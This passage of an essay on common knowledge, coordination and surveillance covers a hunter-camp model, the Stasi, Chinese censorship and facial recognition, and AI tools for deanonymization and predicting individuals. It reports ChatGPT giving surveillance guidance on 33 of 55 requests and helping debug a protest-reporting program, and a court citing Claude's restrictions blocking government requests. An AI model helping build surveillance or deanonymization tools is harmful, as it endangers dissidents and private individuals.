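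In the Harvard Gazette article *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), Thomas said that about 15 percent of participants tried to work together with private knowledge, about 50 percent with shared knowledge and 85 percent with common knowledge. Pinker gave similar figures of about 10 percent, just under half and about 90 percent in a 2016 talk, which the Association for Psychological Science reported in *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*.

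If one of the six hunters expected each of the others to join at Thomas's rates, he would put the chance of success at about 3 percent with private knowledge, 50 percent with shared knowledge and 97 percent with common knowledge. Only common knowledge would raise it above the 80 percent he needs.

However, the comparison favours the theory, because the players risked only a little money and no injury. They also learned about a price from the loudspeaker, whereas the hunters are uncertain about one another's courage. A hunter who hears everybody complain at the same fire may still doubt that his neighbour will turn up with a spear.

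Another experiment found less need for common knowledge. In *You Better Play 7*, Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2013) had people play a coordination game for 13 rounds in randomly matched pairs and varied what the players knew about a piece of advice to choose the option that was best for both. The advice helped in every version, even when each player knew it but didn't know whether the other did. Under some conditions, pairs in which each player also knew that the other knew the advice coordinated more often than pairs with common knowledge, which the researchers had not expected. The players had many rounds, but the hunters may get only one attempt, so the result applies better to mild sanctions that people use every week than to an ambush.

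People cannot think through an endless series of beliefs, so psychologists have also asked what they do instead. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (2026), De Freitas, Huang and Pinker gave 60 participants short stories about two people, such as neighbours who witness a car crash. When the neighbours saw the crash together, participants were 88 percent confident that one of them knew about it, and still 73 percent confident about a belief with six layers of knowing about knowing. When one neighbour did not know that the other knew, participants were much less willing to attribute the layered beliefs to him.

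In a second study, 57 people watched cartoons of two security guards and a coffee spill, then judged whether one guard would be justified in holding a belief with 18 nested layers, too many for anyone to follow. When the guards had seen the spill in full view of each other, 89.5 percent of participants agreed that the belief would be justified. When the guards had been hidden from each other, 17.5 percent still agreed. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people treat an openly witnessed event as common knowledge and sometimes mistake private knowledge for common knowledge.

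In the camp, a hunter who makes the same mistake and assumes that everyone knows how everyone feels may take the first step that the others were waiting for, or he may end up acting alone.

### Does anybody ever have common knowledge?

Pinker's book treats common knowledge as the key to every kind of coordination, from language and money to revolutions. Duncan (2025), in *The Naked Truth*, objected mainly to the personal asides, and Marshall (2025), in *New Scientist*, found the psychology fascinating but the chapter on cancel culture one-sided. Maier makes the more basic objection that philosophers and psychologists disagree about what common knowledge is, and that Pinker's smooth style hides this.

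The economist Tyler Cowen raised a related point when he interviewed Pinker for the podcast *Conversations with Tyler*. Drivers at a traffic circle coordinate well enough by slowing down and glancing at each other, without any infinite loop of beliefs, and Cowen asked how much coordination works that way.

The philosopher Lederman (2017) argues in *Uncommon Knowledge* that people never have common knowledge, or even an approximation of it. The argument starts from small differences in how people perceive things. Two men looking at a column of smoke may judge its height slightly differently, so each must allow that it may look a little shorter to the other. Each must also allow that the other allows for this, and so on. After enough steps, neither can rule out a chain of beliefs that ends with somebody seeing hardly any smoke. Other philosophers reject the claim about perception, and the dispute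 is still open.

If Lederman is right, common knowledge can't be necessary for coordination, because people coordinate every day. But that doesn't explain why the loudspeaker worked so much better than the messenger. Information can be public in the ordinary sense even if no one has endless layers of belief about who knows what. The studies by De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people respond directly to information being public, and work out a few of those layers only when they need them.

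Game theorists have a weaker notion, common p-belief, which would also be enough for the hunters. It means that everyone believes something with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on. If the six have common belief at 90 percent that the attack is on, and each joins when he is in that state, then each is at least 90 percent sure of the other five. That is above the 80 percent he needs, so he can join without being certain that his friends will keep their nerve. Lederman directs his argument at this version too, so it is disputed as well.

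### Whispering and meeting

The hunters therefore need to make their resolve public among themselves. The easiest way is to talk about it at the evening fire, where the strongest man would hear them. If they whisper instead, he may hear nothing, but each hunter learns much less about the others.

The conflict starts in the first conversation, when a man sounds out a partner with a hint he can later deny. Pinker and his former student James Lee asked people about a man who invites a colleague up to his flat, either to see the view from his balcony or openly for sex. According to the Association for Psychological Science, participants grew less certain with each added layer (what she thinks he thinks, and so on) when the man hinted, but stayed certain at every layer when he was blunt. The study was about seduction, bribes and threats, but a hint about killing someone should work the same way.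 The doubt that lets the speaker deny the hint also leaves the partner unsure whether he meant it.

Even blunt talk spreads knowledge unevenly if it happens in pairs. If Adam visits the other five one at a time, he learns where all of them stand, but each of them has heard only from Adam. This still helps, because a hunter who is certain of Adam needs only two more out of the other four. He will join if he gives each of those four at least about a 0.58 chance of joining, instead of 0.67. If he is certain of two men, about 0.42 is enough. A small core of committed men can therefore make it much safer for the next man to join, even if the whole group never meets.

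An open meeting gives the hunters far more confidence in one another. If one man stands up at the fire and five others shout their agreement, each may be practically certain that the rest will join. But the strongest man also learns of the plan, and he may attack one of them that night or send for his brothers. If a hunter's payoff is 4 when the group's attack succeeds and −16 when it fails, joining is worthwhile only if the chance that the strongest man wrecks the attack is below 20 percent.

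Mild sanctions create no conflict, since people who mock or scold a man usually want him to hear, as the Ju/'hoansi did. The conflict also disappears when action follows at once. If the six shout and seize him in the same moment, the warning comes too late for him to use, so their coordination has stayed private for as long as it needed to.

Common knowledge is logically compatible with secrecy because it always belongs to a particular group. Six men can have it while the seventh knows nothing, and small groups have several ways to arrange this.

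The six can hold a closed meeting on a hunting trip without the strongest man, where they can talk bluntly, watch each other's faces and settle who does what. They need a reason to be away together, because he is likely to wonder why all six of his fellow hunters left without him. *Common Knowledge on Networks* (2015) offers some theoretical support for the advantage of close-knit groups. It found that how well people do at tasks requiring common knowledge depends mainly on local clustering, which is the extent to which a person's contacts know one another, and on how often the person links others together. In a camp of thirty, almost everyone's contacts know one another.

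If the men can't all meet, a trusted go-between, Adam, can partly replace a meeting by telling each man that the others have agreed and that he has told them all the same thing. This works better than passing word from one man to the next, provided that they all trust Adam and know that the others trust him too. But the plan then depends on the accuracy of Adam's reports. If he has exaggerated one man's answer to encourage the rest, they will all count on more support than that man offered.

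The last way is to use a signal that means nothing to the target. The six agree to act when the oldest of them throws a bone into the fire. Everyone sees the bone, so the moment is common knowledge among the six, but the strongest man thinks the old man is just finishing his dinner. The signal replaces the messages between Adam and Ben with something they can all see at once. They still need the earlier agreement, because somebody has to explain what the bone means, and the signal doesn't show whether any of them has lost his nerve since.

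### Why larger groups find it harder

All these methods work less well as the group grows. Sixty men can't disappear for an afternoon as easily as six can. If each person has a 5 percent chance of leaking the plan, as assumed earlier, a plan shared by sixty people gets out about 95 percent of the time. A go-between who could see five people in an evening would need nearly two weeks to reach the other fifty-nine, and the first people he saw might have changed their minds by then.

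Members of larger groups also have many more opinions to keep track of. In a group of six, each man has five others to worry about, and each of those five has views about five people, which makes 25 second-hand opinions. In a group of sixty, the number is 59 × 59, or 3,481. Nobody can learn all of these through private conversations. A public event informs everyone at once, so large groups depend on public events much more than small ones do, and their rulers have more reason to censor them.

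Large groups have the advantage that they can sometimes do without secrecy. Pinker told the podcast *Social Science Bites* that autocrats fear common knowledge of their failings because no regime has enough firepower to intimidate every citizen. If a million people fill the streets, it may not matter much that the ruler saw the protest announced in advance. But growing from the first few hundred protesters to a million is difficult, because a few hundred people who have announced where they will gather are easy to arrest.

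## A stronger party that listens

The hunters in the camp of thirty have to recruit one another out of the strongest man's hearing, because an open call to attack would give him time to strike first. His obvious response is to listen. He doesn't need to hear much, and if the others know he is listening, he may never have to punish anyone.

### Five risky conversations

In the six-man game, a hunter who gives each of the others a 0.7 chance of joining puts success at about 84 percent, just above the 80 percent he needs. That estimate assumes the strongest man knows nothing of the plan. Suppose one hunter has to recruit the other five in separate conversations, and the strongest man has a 5 percent chance of overhearing each one. If he overhears any of them, the plan fails and everyone who joined loses 16. The plan stays secret with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. The chance that it stays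 secret and enough men turn up is 0.77 × 0.84, or about 0.65. The average payoff from joining is now 20 × 0.65 − 16 = −3, so everyone stays at home.

More confidence in one another wouldn't help, because the plan would succeed only 77 percent of the time even if each man were certain that the other five would come. If each man gives each of the others a 0.7 chance of coming, joining becomes worthwhile only when the risk per conversation falls below about 0.9 percent. The strongest man can therefore keep the camp from uniting by overhearing about one conversation in a hundred.

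The calculation treats the five leaks as independent, meaning that overhearing one conversation makes him neither more nor less likely to overhear another. This may be wrong. If all five conversations happen on the same path, he may hear either all of them or none. The plan then stays secret 95 percent of the time and succeeds 79.5 percent of the time, which is still just short of what the hunters need to leave home. If he could never overhear more than one of the five, the plan would stay secret only 75 percent of the time, and the hunters would again stay at home.

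The assumption that a single leak ruins the plan matters more. A man who overhears "He was hard on you yesterday" may not realise that anyone is recruiting. If he learns enough to act on from only one in ten of the conversations he overhears, the plan succeeds about 82 percent of the time, and the hunters should go ahead.

### Secret listening and known listening

The hunters stay at home because they believe the strongest man may overhear them. If they think he catches 5 percent of their conversations, they do nothing, even if he is asleep. If he listens without their knowledge, they go ahead with their plans, and he discovers about 23 percent of those plans. A ruler therefore has a reason to hide his listening if he wants to catch plotters, and to advertise it if he mainly wants to deter them. He can get some of both benefits by letting everyone know that he has informers without revealing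 who they are.

Hidden informers also make people doubt one another. Suppose each hunter, knowing there may be an informer in the camp, lowers his estimate of the chance that each of the others will act from 0.7 to 0.6. He then has to put the chance of success at only 68 percent, even if nobody overhears anything. Fewer people now complain at the fire, so he also has little evidence that the others are braver than he thinks.

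When surveillance works as a deterrent, there are no plots to discover and nobody to arrest, so a quiet camp may be either contented or frightened. To learn what surveillance does, researchers have to compare places or periods with more and less of it.

### Informers in East Germany

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989 and between 170,000 and 190,000 unofficial informers in a country of about 16 million people, or roughly one informer for every 90 people. If informers had been spread evenly, someone recruiting five people would have had about a 5 percent chance of approaching at least one informer, and someone recruiting 59 about a 48 percent chance. Dissidents faced a higher risk because the Stasi targeted them with informers.

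In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) studied the long-term effects of this on people. They compared areas on either side of administrative borders and used features of the Stasi's own organisation to isolate differences in spying that were unrelated to the local population. A simple comparison of heavily and lightly watched areas would mislead, because the Stasi may have sent more spies to places where people already distrusted the state.

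They found that people in areas with more spies had less trust in other people and in institutions after reunification. Incomes and self-employment were lower there too, and unemployment was higher. An earlier version, *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2016), also reported that people in these areas were less socially active and that more of them moved away during the 1990s and 2000s.

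Informers may have taught people to doubt their neighbours, which would explain the lasting distrust. But the researchers measured trust after the Stasi had gone, so their results don't show how many coalitions its informers prevented. East Germans could also read their own files from 1992, and some learned that a friend or relative had reported on them. Part of the distrust may come from these discoveries rather than from years of knowing that anyone might be an informer.

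### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched 9,267 incidents of unrest in China (protests, demands and threats) reported in the news between 2014 and 2020 with 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and companies that make facial-recognition AI. When unrest in a prefecture (a unit of local government below the province) rose by one standard deviation, the agencies' purchases of this AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

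It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because agencies buy most where they expect trouble. To address this, Beraja and colleagues compared unrest across prefectures during weather that makes it more likely. Such weather led to less unrest where police already had more facial-recognition technology. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, which suggests that the result isn't simply due to some prefectures being richer or more modern.

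This is fairly strong evidence that the technology suppresses some unrest, but it doesn't show how. Police may have arrested the likely organisers, or people may have stayed at home because they expected the cameras to recognise them. The prefectures also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest, so the software was part of a wider change in policing. News reports may miss some protests because the state controls the Chinese press, but the researchers found very similar counts in other sources, such as Radio Free Asia. They also caution that China's political stability does not depend primarily on AI.

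Eavesdropping can catch five men planning an attack, while facial recognition can identify them afterwards. In the hunters' game, being identified would increase what a man loses when an attack fails. If the loss rose from 16 to 26, he would need about an 87 percent chance of success instead of 80 percent, so an 84 percent chance would no longer be enough.

### What people stop saying

The best-known study of self-censorship under surveillance concerns Wikipedia. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. In his 2016 article *Chilling Effects*, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney examined monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, over 32 months before and after the news broke. Views fell by at least a fifth, and the long-term trend also turned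 downward.

Reading an encyclopedia is legal, and almost none of these readers could have had reason to expect punishment. If the prospect of being watched deterred some of them, it should have a much greater effect on someone thinking of proposing an attack on a violent man. But Penney could only see total views, so he couldn't ask readers why they stayed away. Public interest in terrorism may have been falling for other reasons. People who avoid a web page may also still talk freely to their friends.

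Self-censorship protects a ruler from plots but also leaves him badly informed. If the hunters stop complaining because the strongest man might hear, their preference falsification hides their opinions from him as well as from one another. He can no longer tell which of them hate him, because men who would kill him if three others went first laugh at his jokes just as his loyal friends do.

### Too much talk and too many false alarms

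A ruler of millions also has far more to listen to than a man in a camp. If East Germans had gossiped only in pairs, and for about 52 minutes a day like the Americans who wore recorders in the earlier study, they would have produced about 7 million hours of gossip every day. Hearing all of it would have taken nearly 870,000 people working eight-hour shifts, more than nine times the Stasi's full-time staff.

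Listeners also have to work out which conversations matter. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 concerns a plot, and a listener recognises 90 percent of these but mistakes 1 percent of innocent conversations for plots. Out of a million conversations, he will identify 90 plots and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so more than 99 percent of his suspects will be innocent. If the ruler punishes them all, he will make thousands of new enemies, and people who expect to be punished either way have less reason to avoid plotting.

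Informers add errors of their own. If the strongest man gives meat for every warning, a hungry man has a reason to invent one. A jealous man can use a false warning to get rid of a rival. An informer can also protect people by leaving them out of his reports. The strongest man can compare several informers' stories, as the people in a camp compare complaints, but then he has to recruit and reward more informers.

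### Leipzig in 1989

East Germany is a good test of how much these limits matter, because the Stasi had more informers per person than almost any other secret police and the government it protected still fell. In June 1989 the Stasi counted about 160 opposition groups with some 2,500 members. At the end of August its head, Erich Mielke, asked his regional commanders whether an uprising like the one of 17 June 1953 was about to break out, and one assured him that it wasn't.

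In Leipzig, several thousand people marched after the Monday prayers for peace on 25 September, and about 70,000 marched on 9 October. By early November the crowds had grown to hundreds of thousands, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

The Stasi may have counted the activists quite accurately, but it could not count the much larger number of people who would march once enough others had, because they belonged to no group and told nobody what they wanted. Many of them probably didn't know they would march until they saw the crowds. They also didn't need to recruit one another in conversations that someone could overhear. The prayers took place every Monday at the same church, so everyone, including the Stasi, knew the time and place.

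Poor information was only part of the government's problem. On 9 October 1989 it had thousands of police, soldiers and militia in Leipzig and knew exactly where the march would be, but they didn't stop it. Soviet troops, who had crushed the uprising of 1953, stayed in their barracks. If the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had been willing to use them, the marchers might have lost despite the Stasi's poor forecast. Thousands of East Germans had also left for the West through Hungary that summer and autumn, which showed that discontent was widespread even if nobody talked about it.

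After the 1953 uprising, East Germany went 36 years without another on that scale. Informers probably helped to prevent one, although the presence of Soviet troops makes it impossible to say how much. Listening seems to have worked against small groups that needed secrecy, but it worked badly against a large crowd that met in public, once people no longer expected to be shot at.

### Why a ruler needs his supporters to talk

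A ruler who learns of a plot still needs people willing to act against it. They expect a reward and must believe he will give it once the danger has passed. The economist Roger Myerson calls the temptation to deny such debts a central problem of politics. His paper *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008) uses a game-theoretic model to show that a leader who answers to nobody can credibly recruit only limited support, and that he does better by organising his supporters into a court that could bring him down.

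A simplified version set in the camp shows why. The strongest man has four supporters and owes each of them meat worth 5. Losing one supporter would leave him worse off by only 3, because the other three would still protect him. Losing all four would leave him worse off by 30, because the other hunters would then overpower him.

If the supporters can't talk to one another, he can cheat one of them without the others finding out. He saves 5 and loses 3, so he gains by cheating. Each supporter can see that he might be the one cheated, so he has reason to withhold his help. If they can talk, and would all desert when he cheats any of them, cheating one saves him 5 but loses him 30. Cheating all four saves him 20 and still loses him 30. He does better to pay them all, and because they know this, they can trust him.

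The supporters also have to expect one another to desert together, which is the same coordination problem the hunters faced. A court helps because a complaint made there reaches everyone at once. Myerson finds that, under a stricter condition on which agreements can last, a leader can't recruit any supporters without this kind of check on his power.

This limits how a ruler who listens can act on what he hears. He wants his supporters to discuss unpaid debts but never his overthrow, yet both conversations may begin with "He still hasn't given me my share." If he punishes people for saying this, they will stop saying it and his promises will lose their value, so he has to tolerate much of what he hears at his own court.

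Myerson's result comes from a model, and real rulers can also hold supporters through fear, kinship or shared beliefs. The check protects only supporters. The strongest man's four friends may use their power over him to secure their own meat while he keeps robbing everyone else.

### What AI changes for the listener

Language models can read and sort far more messages than any human staff could, which removes much of the limit on how many a stronger party can monitor. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could work out who had written posts under a pseudonym. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the identifying details, and gave an agent a summary of what each person had written. The agent correctly named 226 of them, or 67 percent, and named the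 wrong person 25 times. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

At that price, one search for each of East Germany's 16 million people would cost between $16 million and $64 million, or at most about $700 for every full-time employee of the Stasi. Identifying an author differs from judging whether he is plotting, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale. But it supports the conclusion of Lermen and colleagues that the models mainly reduce cost. A skilled investigator with hours to spend on each person would have noticed the same clues the agents relied on.

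The 67 percent is probably too high for people who are trying to stay anonymous, because these users had chosen to link their accounts to their real names. A more realistic test used interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had partly redacted and published. The agent named 11 of 33 scientists, and the researchers judged nine of those names correct, though they couldn't confirm every match. All of these tests used public text, and a government that can read private messages would have more text to use.

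When reading takes few resources, a system can also check its suspects twice, which reduces false alarms. Lermen and colleagues matched Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles, with the system set to be right 99 percent of the time when it named someone. At that setting, a quick search found only 4.4 percent of the matches. Adding a slower step, in which a model reasoned about the best candidates, raised this to 45.1 percent.

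A similar second reading could reduce the 10,000 false alarms in the earlier example. If it kept 90 percent of the real plots and only 1 percent of the innocent conversations, 81 plots and about 100 false alarms would remain, so nearly half of the flagged conversations would be real plots. This assumes that the second reading doesn't repeat the mistakes of the first, which is doubtful if the same model does both.

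Governments were using software to look for suspects before language models existed. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) mentions SKYNET, a US programme that analysed the communications records of 55 million people to estimate who might have links to terrorism. Among that many people, an error rate of 0.1 percent would produce 55,000 false suspects.

Building such tools has also become easier. Hussain put 55 plainly worded requests for help with surveillance to ChatGPT between March and May 2026, and it gave substantive guidance on 33 of them. The requests weren't a representative sample, and some could have had innocent purposes, so the result shows that ChatGPT can give such help, but not how often it does. In at least one real case, users asked ChatGPT to debug a program for finding human-rights protests on social media and reporting them to the Chinese authorities.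 OpenAI, which linked the users' accounts to China, banned them in February 2025.

AI also makes a ruler less dependent on informers, because it can read people's messages directly. This removes the informer's reasons to lie, but people can still lie in their messages, and the model can misread them. AI also can't read complaints that nobody has expressed, and people may say even less if they think a machine reads everything than if they suspect a neighbour. In the autumn of 1989, the Stasi would have learned more about the 2,500 activists by reading messages better, but perhaps very little about the people who joined them.

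The effect on Myerson's limit is less certain. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese public security agencies that had bought more facial recognition later hired fewer police, and a larger share of those they hired had skilled desk jobs. If machines do more of the watching, a ruler has fewer people to pay and fewer promises to keep. But he still needs people to make arrests, and they have to trust him.

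### A supplier that refuses

The Stasi needed the cooperation of more than a quarter of a million people, and an informer can refuse. A government that uses AI to read its citizens' communications needs far fewer people, but it may need the consent of the company that supplies the model. Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had a dispute over this in 2026.

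According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the department asked Anthropic in the autumn of 2025 to let it use the company's Claude models "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree.

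Anthropic's chief executive refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can now combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The limit on volume applies here too, since such records reveal little about most people until somebody has the time to put them together.

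The department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. The district court ruled in August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a separate designation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority thought the department had ample grounds to see a security risk, partly because Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also held that balancing such risks is a job for the president and the secretary.

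Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

The dispute suggests how weak a supplier's refusal can be. The department's contracts had always prohibited using Claude to watch Americans, and the dispute is not evidence that the department did so. But the district court found that the restriction existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the department used the model. If Hegseth was right about the other suppliers, the government could also get the same work from them, as a ruler can replace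 a reluctant informer.

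## A stronger party that predicts or manipulates

A ruler who only listens has to wait until somebody complains. If he can predict who is likely to oppose him, he can act against them before they say anything. If he can manipulate people, he can let them talk freely and change what they believe about him or one another.

### Removing a go-between

The strongest man in the camp of thirty can act against a plot before anyone has started one. He only needs a good guess about who would join and who would bring the others together.

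Suppose three of the six hunters live at one end of the camp and three at the other, and the two ends hardly speak. A widow with family at both ends carries news between them. An attack needs four men, so neither end can mount one alone. If the strongest man gets rid of the widow, he splits the six into two groups of three without harming any of the hunters or making them hate him less.

While the widow was there, each hunter gave each of the others a 0.7 chance of joining, so the chance of success was about 84 percent. Without her, a hunter might still give his two neighbours 0.7 but give the three men at the far end only 0.3. The chance of success then falls to about 42 percent, well below the 80 percent he needs. Even if he is certain that both neighbours will join, the chance is only 66 percent.

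The strongest man can drive the widow out, but her relatives would notice and resent it. He can bribe her with meat, which takes only one bribe, whereas he would have to bribe three of the six hunters to leave fewer than four. Or he can send one of the families to camp at another waterhole, away from her. A government does much the same when it posts a popular officer to a distant garrison, which may look like a routine transfer to an outsider.

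These methods work best where a few people hold a network together. In a real camp of thirty, almost everyone talks to everyone else, so someone would soon take over from the widow. If three people linked the two ends and the strongest man had an 80 percent chance of identifying each, he would find all three only about half the time. Large, scattered groups usually have fewer links for their size, so they are more vulnerable.

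Some governments already act on predictions about individuals. Hussain describes a Chinese system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, that reportedly links people's identity cards to their physical characteristics and checks their behaviour for supposed signs of instability. The authorities have sometimes intervened based on uncertain probabilities.

### How well models forecast individuals

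Frightened people hide their opinions, so a ruler who wants to find likely opponents has to infer what they think from other things he knows about them. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a language model can make such inferences. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and a model then used the transcripts to answer survey questions as each person would. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) reports that the simulations in the original 2024 work matched people's answers 85 percent as accurately as people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

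A revision from November 2026 used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and compared several kinds of background information.

| Basis for the guess | Survey answers right |
|---|---|
| The commonest answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best of these simulations reached about 92 percent of people's own consistency. Giving everyone the most common answer would have reached 75 percent, so the model closed about two-thirds of the gap between knowing nothing about a person and matching that person's own consistency.

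A ruler who knows only someone's age, sex, race and party would learn very little from the model. But he wouldn't need two hours of conversation. When Park and colleagues removed 80 percent of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent.

The model did much worse at predicting choices in five games that participants played for real money, including a public-goods game and a prisoner's dilemma. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed simulations missed people's choices by an average of 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everybody missed by 0.28, so the interviews and surveys gave no advantage over that simple guess. The simulated players also tended to choose the most profitable option more often than real people did.

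This matters for the hunters because joining an attack is more like a choice in a public-goods game than an answer to a survey. A ruler with such a model might learn who dislikes him but not who would take a risk alongside others. He might also overestimate free-riding and be surprised when people join the attack.

Other tests of these "digital twins" have been less favourable. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared people with their simulations in 19 studies covering 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The simulations drew on each person's answers to more than 500 questions, but their average correlation with the person's real responses was only 0.20. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that models predicting personality from people's writing often stayed close to the population average, which can keep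 average error low even when a model has learned little about any particular person.

Groups are easier to predict than individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a system that got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3 percent of the time, though the methods it was compared with scored between 76.8 and 82.9 percent. If a ruler knows that young men in one city are angrier than those in another, he can decide where to send police, but he still doesn't know which individuals to arrest.

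All these participants volunteered and had little reason to lie. Someone who resents a violent ruler would be more guarded with the ruler's interviewer, so the figures probably overstate how accurately the ruler could predict the people he most wants to identify.

### How well protest can be forecast

Governments can predict some protests from the calendar. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) describes official notices telling Chinese local governments to be more vigilant around Qingming, the spring festival when people honour the dead. The festival has often been a focus for protest, and in recent years it has drawn attention to those killed in the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989. Officials also expect trouble around major political meetings. Beforehand, they try to pre-empt it by giving benefits to some people and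 repressing others, which doesn't require a model of what particular people think.

*"Beating the News" with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan et al., 2014) describes an automated system that had been forecasting unrest in ten Latin American countries since November 2012, using tweets, news, blogs and economic data. An independent team checked the forecasts against events. The system did better than forecasts based on how often protests had happened before, and it anticipated the rise and fall in protests in Brazil in June 2013.

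Many protests are easy to forecast because organisers announce them. Their growth is much harder to forecast, as the Stasi found in Leipzig, because it depends on people's hidden thresholds for joining in.

### False alarms and the enemies they make

Like listening for plots, predicting who will organise resistance produces mostly false alarms, because organisers are also rare. In a country of a million adults, perhaps 100 would organise resistance if they had the chance. A model that correctly identifies 80 of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else gives the ruler a list of 80 organisers and 19,998 other people.

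If the ruler jails everyone on the list, 20 organisers are still free. If one in a hundred of the innocent people jailed has a brother or friend who takes up resistance in response, there are 200 new organisers, and he faces 220 instead of 100. He comes out ahead only if fewer than about 0.4 percent of the wrongful arrests produce a new opponent. Fear may keep the rate below that, but he has no reliable way of knowing.

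He could use a stricter test. If it picks out only 20 of the 100 organisers and one in 10,000 innocent people, the list will contain about 100 innocent people. That is still five for every organiser on it, and 80 organisers remain free.

Pre-emption also makes it hard for a ruler to learn from mistaken predictions. Once he jails a suspect, he can't see whether that person would have organised against him. To test his model, he would have to leave some suspects free and watch what they do, which means accepting the risk he was trying to remove.

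The strongest man in the camp has far fewer people to judge, but he can still make a dangerous mistake. If only three hunters are willing to attack him, he is safe. If he then beats a fourth man over a minor slight, that man may join them and make the group large enough to attack.

When a ruler acts on a false alarm, the mistake does him less harm if the suspect never learns of it. A man who misses a promotion, or loses friends because of a rumour, may not know that anyone has punished him. This gives a ruler with uncertain predictions a reason to prefer manipulation to arrests.

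### Blocking talk of joint action

One way to manipulate people is to stop them from hearing one another. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, studied which posts Chinese censors remove. They downloaded posts from 1,382 websites in the first half of 2011, before the censors could read them, and later checked which ones had disappeared.

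The censors left most criticism of the government alone. On three policy issues, including the one-child policy, they deleted about 10 percent of posts. But on three events that might have brought people together, such as protests in Inner Mongolia, they deleted about 80 percent. For both the issues and the events, they treated praise and criticism of the state alike.

The 80 percent figure comes from three clear-cut cases. Across all surges of discussion about such events, the share of deleted posts was on average 27 percentage points higher than at quieter times. It didn't rise during surges about news or government policy.

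Some of the deleted posts had little to do with politics. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a rumour spread that the iodine in salt protects against radiation, and people in Zhejiang province rushed to buy salt. Censors deleted much of the discussion. They also deleted every post on a local website that supported Chen Fei, an environmental activist who had the central government's support. King and colleagues think the reason was probably his record of organising, since he had founded an organisation with more than 400 registered members. He could have done what the widow did, but in a much larger network.

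On this interpretation, the government tolerates common knowledge of grievances but not common knowledge that people are about to act. This policy could work for the same reason that shared resentment wasn't enough for the six hunters.

Other researchers dispute how tolerant the censors are. *Dilemma of Criticism* cites the rival view that the Communist Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* (Gueorguiev and Malesky, 2019) re-examined the 2013 finding, taking public consultations into account. Officials who leave critical replies online after asking for comments on a policy may not tolerate the same criticism at another time. The data are from 2011, and censors may follow different rules now.

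### Changing the subject

Deleting posts can anger the people who wrote them. Distraction avoids this by drawing people's attention elsewhere while leaving them free to speak. Observers had long believed that the Chinese government paid people to argue with its critics online. In their 2017 study, King and colleagues tested this with leaked emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people. The emails contained 43,757 posts written on official instructions.

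A random sample of 200 leaked posts contained no arguments with critics and no taunting of foreign countries. About 80 percent of all the leaked posts were cheerleading, such as praise for revolutionary martyrs. Government offices and their employees wrote nearly all of them, apparently without extra pay.

The posts came in bursts. Within hours of deadly riots in Shanshan, Xinjiang, the office reported that it had created hundreds of posts about subjects such as local economic development. The largest burst, of more than 18,000 posts, came around the Qingming festival. This timing fits a policy of distracting people when they might gather, although some bursts may have been holiday propaganda.

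King and colleagues estimate that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year. They extrapolated this figure from about 30,000 leaked posts in one district, scaling up nearly 15,000 times, so the true number could be very different. They say they could not measure whether the posts distract anyone. By their estimate, only about one in 178 posts on commercial sites was fabricated, though the fabricated posts would have been more noticeable during a burst.

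### Planted mistrust

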